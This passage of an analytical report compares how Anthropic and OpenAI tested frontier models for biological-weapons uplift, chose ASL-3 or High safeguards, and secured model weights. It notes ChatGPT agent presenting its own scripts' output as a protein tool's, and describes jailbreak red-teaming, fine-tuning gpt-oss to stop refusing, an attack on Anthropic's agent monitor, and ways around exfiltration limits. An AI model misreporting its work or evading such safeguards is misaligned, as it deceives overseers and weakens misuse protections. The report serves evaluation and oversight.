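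Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the level meant for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. These results were clearer. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks. The other two were less clear, partly because models could find some answers in published literature. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the reported error. An expert who spent two days with helpful-only versions found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that the model was "substantially below" its ASL-4 thresholds.

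### How Anthropic explained the decision

In Anthropic's summary of the evidence, Opus 4 had better biology knowledge in specific areas, used tools better, and showed mixed performance on knowledge about dangerous weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to the weights of Opus 4 at the same time as the classifier guards began to screen its conversations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a plainer account in an interview with TIME, reported in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that when the company is unsure whether it can exclude the risk of helping a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution". He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

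Kaplan described a greater danger than the published results show. He told TIME that, according to Anthropic's modelling, someone might be able to synthesise a pandemic virus with Opus 4's help. In the published trial, novices wrote much better plans with Opus 4, but all of those plans contained critical failures. Anthropic estimates how this uplift would carry over to real success using what it calls "a probabilistic model", which it has not published.

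### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Under the policy, Anthropic had to show that Sonnet 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic pointed to the trial, in which Sonnet 4 users gained much less than Opus 4 users, and to Deloitte's judgement that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the virology troubleshooting questions. Anthropic concluded that the improvements were noteworthy but "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

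This argument is weaker than the one for protecting Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, which put it in the range Anthropic had set for models "requiring additional evaluation". Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in threshold, but the test clears a model only if it scores below the rule-out threshold. Participants in the Sonnet 4 group of the uplift trial had also used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

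Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never explained which tests determined its decision. He pointed out that Anthropic repeatedly describes Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which does not establish that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous capabilities. He is right about that, but the comparison with Sonnet 3.7 provides some evidence. If Sonnet 3.7 was safely below the threshold and Sonnet 4 is only slightly more capable, Sonnet 4 may be safely below it too. Anthropic's case thus depends heavily on having been right about Sonnet 3.7, which also had a score in the doubtful zone and which Anthropic had said might be only one model away from needing ASL-3.

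Stein-Perlman argues more broadly that companies underestimate their models' abilities because they do too little to draw them out. If that applies here, it matters more for Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. Underestimating Opus 4 would not have changed its protections unless it needed ASL-4, but underestimating Sonnet 4 would have left the weights of a model near the threshold protected only by the ASL-2 Security Standard.

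### What the tests measure

Ho and Berg examined the biological-risk tests of eight AI companies a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic had published the most, with ten evaluations for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg nevertheless concluded that the industry's tests gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

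Part of Ho and Berg's case concerns the automatically graded question sets that made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations. Models had overtaken human experts on most of the public ones. In one set, models had to find errors that the designers had inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that this reveals much about an attacker, who can look up the correct protocol.

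They gave more weight to the virology troubleshooting test, whose questions rely on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Anthropic had called this test saturated because its models had passed the expert average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score of any model at the time was 43.8%. The two claims are partly compatible, because the test can no longer rule out dangerous capability in a model that passes the expert average, but it still has plenty of room to measure further progress.

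The sceptics' more serious objection is that making a biological weapon takes skills people acquire only by practising in a laboratory, which written tests cannot measure. They also say that the necessary equipment and facilities are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. A written planning exercise can include a plan for getting access to a laboratory, but it does not show that anyone could carry out the plan. Ho and Berg accepted much of this argument but thought it might exaggerate the obstacles. Expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other barriers, and many people already have access to the necessary equipment.

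Ho and Berg nevertheless called the activation "largely justified" because the tests could not rule out the danger. If the rule had required evidence of danger before a developer acted, their criticisms would have been reasons to leave Opus 4 at ASL-2.

They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a finding of danger brings costly safeguards. They would therefore put more trust in tests by outside bodies. Anthropic acted against that incentive when it adopted stricter safeguards for Opus 4, while its decision not to adopt them for Sonnet 4 was consistent with it.

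Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) answered several of these objections that September. The company conceded that written trials are "imperfect proxies" for real attempts, but argued that they still show it is plausible that a model could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet does. It also cited a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. Anthropic attributed the difference between that result and its own to improvements in the models.

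Anthropic had a little evidence about hands-on skill from a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. The company took this as a hint that practical know-how may be less of a barrier than many suppose. The hint is weak because it is hard to detect whether a model helps when nearly everyone succeeds, and success at basic procedures does not establish that novices could manage difficult ones. Anthropic said the pilot gave no strong evidence about uplift in either direction.

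There was little other evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports another small pilot with novices, notes that few public studies had tried to measure such uplift systematically. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to see whether AI could enable non-experts to work at an expert level. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* discusses a later randomised trial by Active Site, in which access to language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the laboratory tasks.

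## Testing and deciding: OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI reached the same position two months after Anthropic. In April 2025 its Safety Advisory Group had found that o3 and o4-mini, then the company's strongest reasoning models, did not reach High in any category, but OpenAI said several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. On 18 June it had forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach High.

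OpenAI admitted in this notice that its tests rest on assumptions about how people would make a weapon, which are hard to check, and that the results cannot definitively predict misuse. It thought it unacceptable to wait for an incident before deciding how much protection was enough. Like Anthropic, it had started building protections before it had a model that called for them. It had put early versions of the planned safeguards on o3, which it still placed below High, and used the experience to fix faults. For the weights, it listed limits on access, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. In *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI official told Axios that the safeguards needed "near perfection", with people quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

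### The tests of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. The model is in the same family as o3 and can search many sources, operate a browser and run code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

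OpenAI ran four question sets on the model, using a helpful-only version with web access.

| Test | Expert baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | 40% on average | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
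| 108 laboratory protocols with an inserted error to find and fix | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Best score of any model, but below both baselines |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two, as were the other models |

These results show little change. ChatGPT agent clearly led only on the protocol test, where it still scored below the median expert. The virology test could no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, because even GPT-4o, a much older model that OpenAI had never treated as High, beat the average expert.

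Web access also makes such scores hard to interpret, since a model may find an answer online instead of working it out. In April, OpenAI published a score of 43% for o3 on the protocol test, just above the median expert's. When OpenAI blocked more sources and reran the test, o3's score fell.

Outside testers saw more of a change. Eight people from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tried the helpful-only version. They judged it about equal to o3 on most tasks and better on those that require finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If o3's chance was the same on every question, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in twenty. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed, so an equally able model with different strengths would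 also score higher on them.

SecureBio's other results were mixed. The agent scored nearly perfectly on a DNA design task and partly succeeded at a simulated pathogen acquisition task, avoiding an error that had stopped earlier models. It failed to run a protein design tool, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the tool's. On two other question sets it scored below o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Two virologists who spent about ten hours with the agent found that it gave better citations than earlier models and could handle several connected requests at once, which they thought offered a clearer path to harm.

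OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried and judged its answers to knowledge questions close to a specialist's. They expected graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience to benefit most. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. High capability, however, concerns novices, and the experts did not dismiss the danger from them. They worried most about a resourceful novice who persists.

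OpenAI tested for the next level up, Critical, by hiring Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, to see whether the model could help design new threats. Its experts found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

### The novice study

OpenAI ran its only experiment with novices to test the safeguards, so participants used a pre-release version of the product rather than the helpful-only model. A vendor recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering subjects other than biology. Each person took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with ChatGPT agent available. The quizzes covered abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax.

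| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The ranges in brackets are this report's calculations from the 95% margins OpenAI gives for each average. They assume that different people took each quiz under the two conditions, which the group sizes suggest.

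OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than a Cohen's d of 0.6, not whether it had any effect at all. A d of 0.6 is a gain of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 14 points on the abrin quiz. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, meaning that if the true effect had been exactly 0.6, a study like this would have shown a gain at least as large as the observed one 95% or 99% of the time. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible, at least for abrin, where the best estimate is a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

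OpenAI concluded, accurately, that the product "did not have a large effect" on the quiz scores. Later in the same document, it cited the study as evidence that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which is true only if "significant" means statistically significant.

The study also provides almost no evidence about what a thief could do with stolen weights, which can be used without the safeguards. If the product helped the novices little, either the model had little to offer or the safeguards limited its help, and the study was not designed to show which.

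### Why OpenAI acted

OpenAI's stated reason was that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High and that recent gains, though each looked minor in isolation, could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning guards against a real mistake, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a jump large enough to act on. But it does not explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent. Nothing in the published scores marks that point, and SecureBio's findings on search come closest to explaining it.

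Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described the danger of ChatGPT agent more strongly than the system card did. In a post, he wrote that the risk was "very real" (quoted in Nolan, 2025). He thought the claim that models only repeat what a search would find "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but believed that releasing it without thorough protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He argued that because materials are easier to get for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and skill, which an unprotected agent could reduce.

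His colleague Keren Gu wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if it could significantly lower the barriers to misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". This goes further than OpenAI's written framework and is close to Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases. Mowshowitz (2025), who quoted the post in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, approved of the reasoning because he thought such safeguards should be used when they might be needed. He also thought OpenAI's decision made it harder to dismiss Anthropic's as paranoia or marketing.

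The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, also praised the decision. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* presents the High classification without definitive evidence as a practice for other developers to follow. She left open how well the protections would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch someone exploiting the system. Her account of the safeguards covers refusals, monitoring, account bans and rapid fixes, but not the security of the weights.

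### GPT-5 and organisational readiness

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August as a family of models, including a fast one, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and treated gpt-5-thinking as High anyway, but for a different reason. It said that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it applied the protections "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

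The test results support this modest description. ChatGPT agent still led on the protocol questions, and o3 led on the multiple-choice questions about unwritten know-how. SecureBio had made the virology test harder by letting questions have several correct answers. This lowered the median expert's score to 22.1%, but every model still scored higher than that.

OpenAI added one new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so models could not look up the answers. They then wrote three questions for each protocol about a mistake in carrying it out. Twelve experts with doctorates answered some of the questions, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold, the score that may signal High capability, at the 80th percentile of their results, 36.4%. Among the models, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage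 point above o3.

SecureBio ran its own question sets ten times on each model and found much the same.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not reported |

The helpful-only versions of the two models were also close to each other on longer tasks. They scored 0.825 and 0.830 on designing a piece of DNA for virology work. On programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15 and o3 scored 0.22, the same as the human baseline. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in these tasks.

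The new results therefore gave OpenAI little reason to think that gpt-5-thinking was more dangerous than o3, and OpenAI did not claim that it was. The protections were already running on ChatGPT agent, so extending them took less work than building them would have. Treating the model as High also meant that OpenAI did not have to decide again at each update whether it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has since treated GPT-5.5 and a further model as High too, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card.

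OpenAI described no new novice study for GPT-5 and again relied on the one from July. Most of the new work tested safeguards, partly because this was the first model treated as High that outside developers could build into their own products. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through developer access and reported 46. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use, and that its monitor would have blocked them. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card.

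METR tested gpt-5-thinking for a different danger, models acting on their own, but its advice in the same document applies to weight security generally. It noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be used internally, or its weights stolen, before release. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further progress.

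### Publishing the weights of gpt-oss

In the same week, OpenAI let anyone download the weights of gpt-oss. No security control can protect a model once its weights are public, so OpenAI had to ask what a capable attacker could modify the model to do.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* simulated that attacker, assuming someone with strong technical skills, biology data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. After training the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, the researchers trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser, rewarding good answers. They then compared it with a helpful-only o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

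The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the test of unwritten know-how and scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its retraining. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a little biological capability to what was already available without advancing the frontier, and OpenAI released the model partly for that reason.

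OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But its training data was small and its tools were simple, so an attacker with better data and tools might get more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI also warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could bring open models to High capability without any single release looking decisive. It had used the same reasoning three weeks earlier to justify protecting ChatGPT agent.

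The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High depends on o3 having been below High, much as Anthropic's case for Sonnet 4 depended on Sonnet 3.7. Stein-Perlman had already written that o3's biology test results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and "certainly don't seem to rule it out", and that OpenAI never explained why it concluded otherwise. OpenAI later corrected the protocol score, which weakened one of those results, but his complaint about the missing explanation stands.

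By August, OpenAI had three models with similar biology scores and handled each differently. It placed o3 below High, treated gpt-5-thinking as High, and released gpt-oss for anyone to download. The differences make more sense as judgements about marginal risk and future models than as measurements of capability. On these tests, someone who stole gpt-5-thinking would have gained little in biology over someone who downloaded gpt-oss and retrained it well, though the retraining takes money and skill. The security around gpt-5-thinking was most useful as preparation for its successors. But publication, unlike a precaution, cannot be undone, so a company that required proof of safety before relaxing its protections would have found it hard to publish gpt-oss on this evidence.

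### Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions compared

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with novices | Up to two days with an unprotected model; plans scored 2.53 times the control group's | One-hour quizzes with a protected product; no large effect | None new |
| Compared with earlier models | Clearly ahead at helping people write plans | Ahead where searching many sources helps | About level with o3 |
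| Stated ground | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | No definitive evidence, but cumulative progress | Readiness for later updates |
| Protections on use | ASL-3 Deployment Standard | Monitors on all traffic, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks | The same monitors, plus controls for outside developers |
| Protections on weights | ASL-3 Security Standard, defined by types of attacker | A list of controls, with no attackers named | The same list |

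Anthropic had better evidence for acting than OpenAI did. Its trial tested novices using an unprotected model, which is the situation its threshold describes, and the result came close to a cutoff it had set in advance. OpenAI used a wider range of outside testers but published no comparable experiment on the unprotected model. It gave expert baselines for its question sets but didn't say what combination of scores would lead it to rate a model High.

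The two companies also worded their doubt differently, in line with the difference between their written rules. Anthropic said that it could not rule the danger out, meaning it had tried and failed to show that the model was safe. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence of danger, which is also true of any harmless model. Taken literally, OpenAI's statement gives no reason to act, so the reasons have to be that the model was on the cusp of dangerous capability, that gains had accumulated, and that OpenAI wished to be ready.

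OpenAI applied its protections somewhat more widely than Anthropic. It ran its monitors on gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of the model, while Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Neither approach is obviously better, since a smaller model may or may not be near the threshold, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not have to justify treating two similar models differently.

Before ChatGPT agent came out, Stein-Perlman had complained more broadly that companies publish scores without saying how they translate into risk or what result would change their minds. OpenAI's July and August documents only partly answer this, with more baselines and one published threshold. His *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) described a larger change. Until that spring, companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. By late August,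 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, so the case for safety rested on safeguards. OpenAI published pages of test results on its safeguards against misuse but only a short description of its controls on the weights.

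## Putting the weight-security standard in place and showing that it is there

Anthropic published more about its weight security than OpenAI did. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic named the attackers it meant to stop and the routes they might take. It also described some of the more than 100 controls it had added to its ASL-2 security to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard.

### Which attackers the standard covers

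Because the standard covers only "most attackers", its strength depends on which ones Anthropic leaves out.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains from zero-day flaws |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
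| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders recruited by a state |
| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, and an attack chain combines several weaknesses to get an intruder from outside to the target.

In 2025 Anthropic excluded state programmes and the ten or so strongest private groups from the scope of its weight security. The reason it gave was that further testing should confirm that Opus 4 "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The scope therefore rested partly on the tests that placed the model below ASL-4. This reason applies only to what a state could do with the weights itself, not to the possibility that it steals them and then leaks or sells them to people whom the model would help.

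Anthropic gave a different reason in its February 2026 Risk Report, writing that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Unlike the 2025 reason, this one would still hold once a model could help a state weapons programme. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic added that summer that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop a state with new zero-day chains.

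### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic worked from six routes of attack but did not match every control to a route, so the table groups each published control under the route it most clearly addresses.

| Route | What an attacker might do | Controls that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Infect a laptop, phish a password, steal a phone | Approved software only, hardware security keys, company-managed devices |
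| Supply chain | Tamper with a software library or development tool | Scanning of outside code, signed changes, extra reviews |
| Physical attack | Break into an office, plant a listening device, coerce an employee | Layered office security, guest management, secure destruction of storage media |
| Cloud systems | Exploit an exposed server or a wrong setting | Separated networks, encryption, restricted storage locations |
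| Privilege escalation | Turn limited access into access to the weights | Two-party approval, minimal permissions, sessions that expire |
| Exfiltration | Send the weights out | Limits on outgoing data, alarms for unusual traffic |

Under two-party approval, an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account can ask for access but cannot grant it. Two employees working together could still get around this control, and so could one employee with a plausible reason and an inattentive colleague.

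Anthropic allows only programs on an approved list to run on company laptops. Ordinary antivirus software instead blocks known bad programs, so it misses malware that nobody has catalogued. Anthropic claims only that its list, with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to the repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and extra review for some changes. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but makes security depend partly on the same kind of model it is meant to protect.

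In a non-binding plan published in October 2024, Anthropic also proposed decoys, including fake model weights that no honest employee would have a reason to open. In May 2025 it said it used honeypots, which are traps of this kind, but did not say whether they included fake weights.

The standard calls for 5 to 10% of employees to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent roles", so it met the requirement near the bottom of the range. The percentage measures effort, and an outsider can learn little from it about how hard the weights are to steal. Anthropic's list of unfinished work is more informative. It begins with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had gaps on the day Anthropic activated the standard, though it did not say how many or where.

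### Slowing the copy

Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data the most unusual and experimental of these controls. They rely on the weights being so large that copying them out over a slow connection takes a long time. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | One-terabyte model | Three-terabyte model |
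|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 278 days |

These sizes and speeds are assumptions for illustration. Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte" and does not publish its limits.

The limit on outbound data can be low because a language model's normal output is small. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so a service would have to send about 250 billion tokens to match the size of a one-terabyte model. Research clusters are harder to restrict because people there have ordinary reasons to move large files.

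Limiting the transfer rate helps only if somebody notices the copying before it finishes. At one megabit per second, copying the weights takes three months, which gives the security team time to notice, but a thief who opens ten such channels needs only nine days. A thief can also round the numbers in the weights to fewer digits, which makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The limit does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a disk.

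At launch, Anthropic called the controls preliminary. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. The work also made Anthropic find out where data was leaving its systems, which it described as useful in itself.

Anthropic thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic (2026) delayed the first stage of this project from May to September and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows people's work, but had not given them matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

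### A footnote changed eight days before the launch

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Opus 4. It changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

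Under version 2.2, a researcher with routine access who copies the weights out of greed or conviction, without help from any state, is a sophisticated insider regardless of skill. The earlier wording could be read as a promise by Anthropic to stop that person.

Anthropic called the change minor, reasoning that mass misuse is more likely to come through jailbreaks than through theft. This fits the weapons threshold, which concerns novices. But it only compares the two routes, so an outsider can accept it and still want to know how likely insider theft is.

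According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow because tighter customer checks and better defences make it harder to get an unguarded model any other way.

Given the timing of the change, Anthropic may have fitted the standard to what it could deliver, but the published record is not enough to tell. Anthropic recorded the change in a public changelog and kept building controls against the excluded group, including two-party approval, which targets people who can request access. However, if someone in that group stole the weights, outsiders could no longer count the theft as a breach of the standard.

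### The companies that host the weights

A LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, goes further and argues that Anthropic has probably broken its policy. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, and in February 2026 customers could use its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. The post starts from the premise that the weights can be no more secure than the companies that hold them. The policy requires protection against corporate espionage teams, so Anthropic must be able to resist such teams at these companies, which the post argues is unlikely.

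One of two possible answers is that the hosts belong to the small group of non-state actors with state-level resources, which the standard excludes. The post rejects this answer because a host would not need zero-day flaws to reach weights on its own machines, and because a list that included companies of that kind would have well over ten names.

The other answer uses version 2.2 and holds that people at a cloud company are out of scope as sophisticated insiders, because they have access to the systems that process the weights. Critics reply that "insiders" ordinarily means a company's own employees, or at most its contractors. They add that, oddly, on this reading a cloud company's chief executive could copy the weights without Anthropic having failed its standard.

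Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note on the post, but the post's author found the note hard to interpret. The policy doesn't specify whose insiders it means, so both readings are possible. The critics' reading is closer to ordinary usage, but the footnote defines the excluded group by access, and the hosts have access.

Protection against theft by the companies that host the weights comes from those companies' own controls. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including separation of its systems from others, insider-threat protections, audit logs, and approval for access to deployed models. It has not published evidence of how well partners meet these requirements. There is good reason to expect a large cloud company not to steal weights, because it would risk its whole business if customers found out, but this incentive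 is not a security control.

### OpenAI's security for High capability

OpenAI has promised only "appropriate security controls" for a High model. It listed its controls for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 but did not say which attackers they should stop or how many staff work on them. It described none of them in as much detail as Anthropic gave for two-party approval.

Outsiders cannot check a claim to meet such a standard. If a criminal group stole the weights of GPT-5, OpenAI could say that its controls had been appropriate and the attacker exceptional, and no published text would contradict it. If the group stole Anthropic's weights instead, Anthropic would have failed to do what it promised, because criminal groups are on the list of attackers its standard covers. Anthropic's standard is only a little easier to check before a theft, but it is clear afterwards whether the theft counts as a failure.

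Comparisons between the companies are limited. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on securing unreleased models, describes security at the leading companies as broadly equivalent to RAND's SL3. This offers only limited reassurance about OpenAI because the judgement covers the industry as a whole. The commentary also cites a 2023 breach in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The breach came two years before OpenAI treated any model as High, so it is weak evidence about the controls that protect GPT-5.

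### What an outsider could check

Anthropic holds several security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors issue them after checking that a company manages security in an orderly way and follows the controls it has declared. The certificates are some evidence of good security, because careless companies fail the audits. But many ordinary software firms hold the same certificates, which do not establish that a cybercrime syndicate would fail to steal the weights.

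Besides certificates, the ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to plan for independent checks of its threat analysis, audits of a sample of its controls to see whether they work, and regular attacks by expert testers who have won recognition in competitions. Outside auditors had already examined the first design of the controls and suggested important improvements. The findings go to Anthropic's management, so the public knows that the audits take place but not what they found.

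Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, come closest to showing whether an attacker could steal the weights. A successful break-in is clear evidence of a weakness, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on the effort behind it. Readers would therefore need to know how long the testers had, what access they started with and whether they tried to reach the weights. Anthropic says its testers look for weaknesses that could compromise the weights, but it publishes none of these details.

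There are good reasons for secrecy, since an exact list of gaps would help a thief. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic listed ten controls on weight security, added caveats to six of them and redacted the caveats. According to rud.is, the report does not identify which six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the caveats are trivial exceptions or large ones.

The usual solution is to let a trusted outsider read the full text and publish a judgement. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would give reviewers a nearly unredacted report and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, would also comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a review could answer the objection about the six caveats, but the August report did not get one because the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not ask for it.

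METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, but not weight security, and revised its assessment in light of changes that Anthropic planned to make. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed its own procedures. By design, this review does not judge "substantive outcomes". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the new reports for their transparency in its commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

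A test of another Anthropic system is an example of useful outside evidence. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. The public knows how long this test took and what came of it, which is more than it knows about any test of the weight controls. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access.

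### Eleven months with the classifier guards off

Disclosed failures are the other kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes a large one. The failure concerns safeguards on use rather than on weights, but it bears on how far an outsider should trust a statement that a control is in place.

Anthropic pays contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and trains the models on the results. It first deployed models with the ASL-3 classifier guards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the guards did not block anything on the platforms these contractors used. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 per person, although some people only rated a fixed set of answers.

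The cause was a flag meant for internal use only. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so checking the logs would not have revealed the problem. A central part of Anthropic's Deployment Standard was missing on one of its platforms from the standard's first day, and for most of a year the company's routine checks did not detect this.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers its weapons threshold describes, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous answers.

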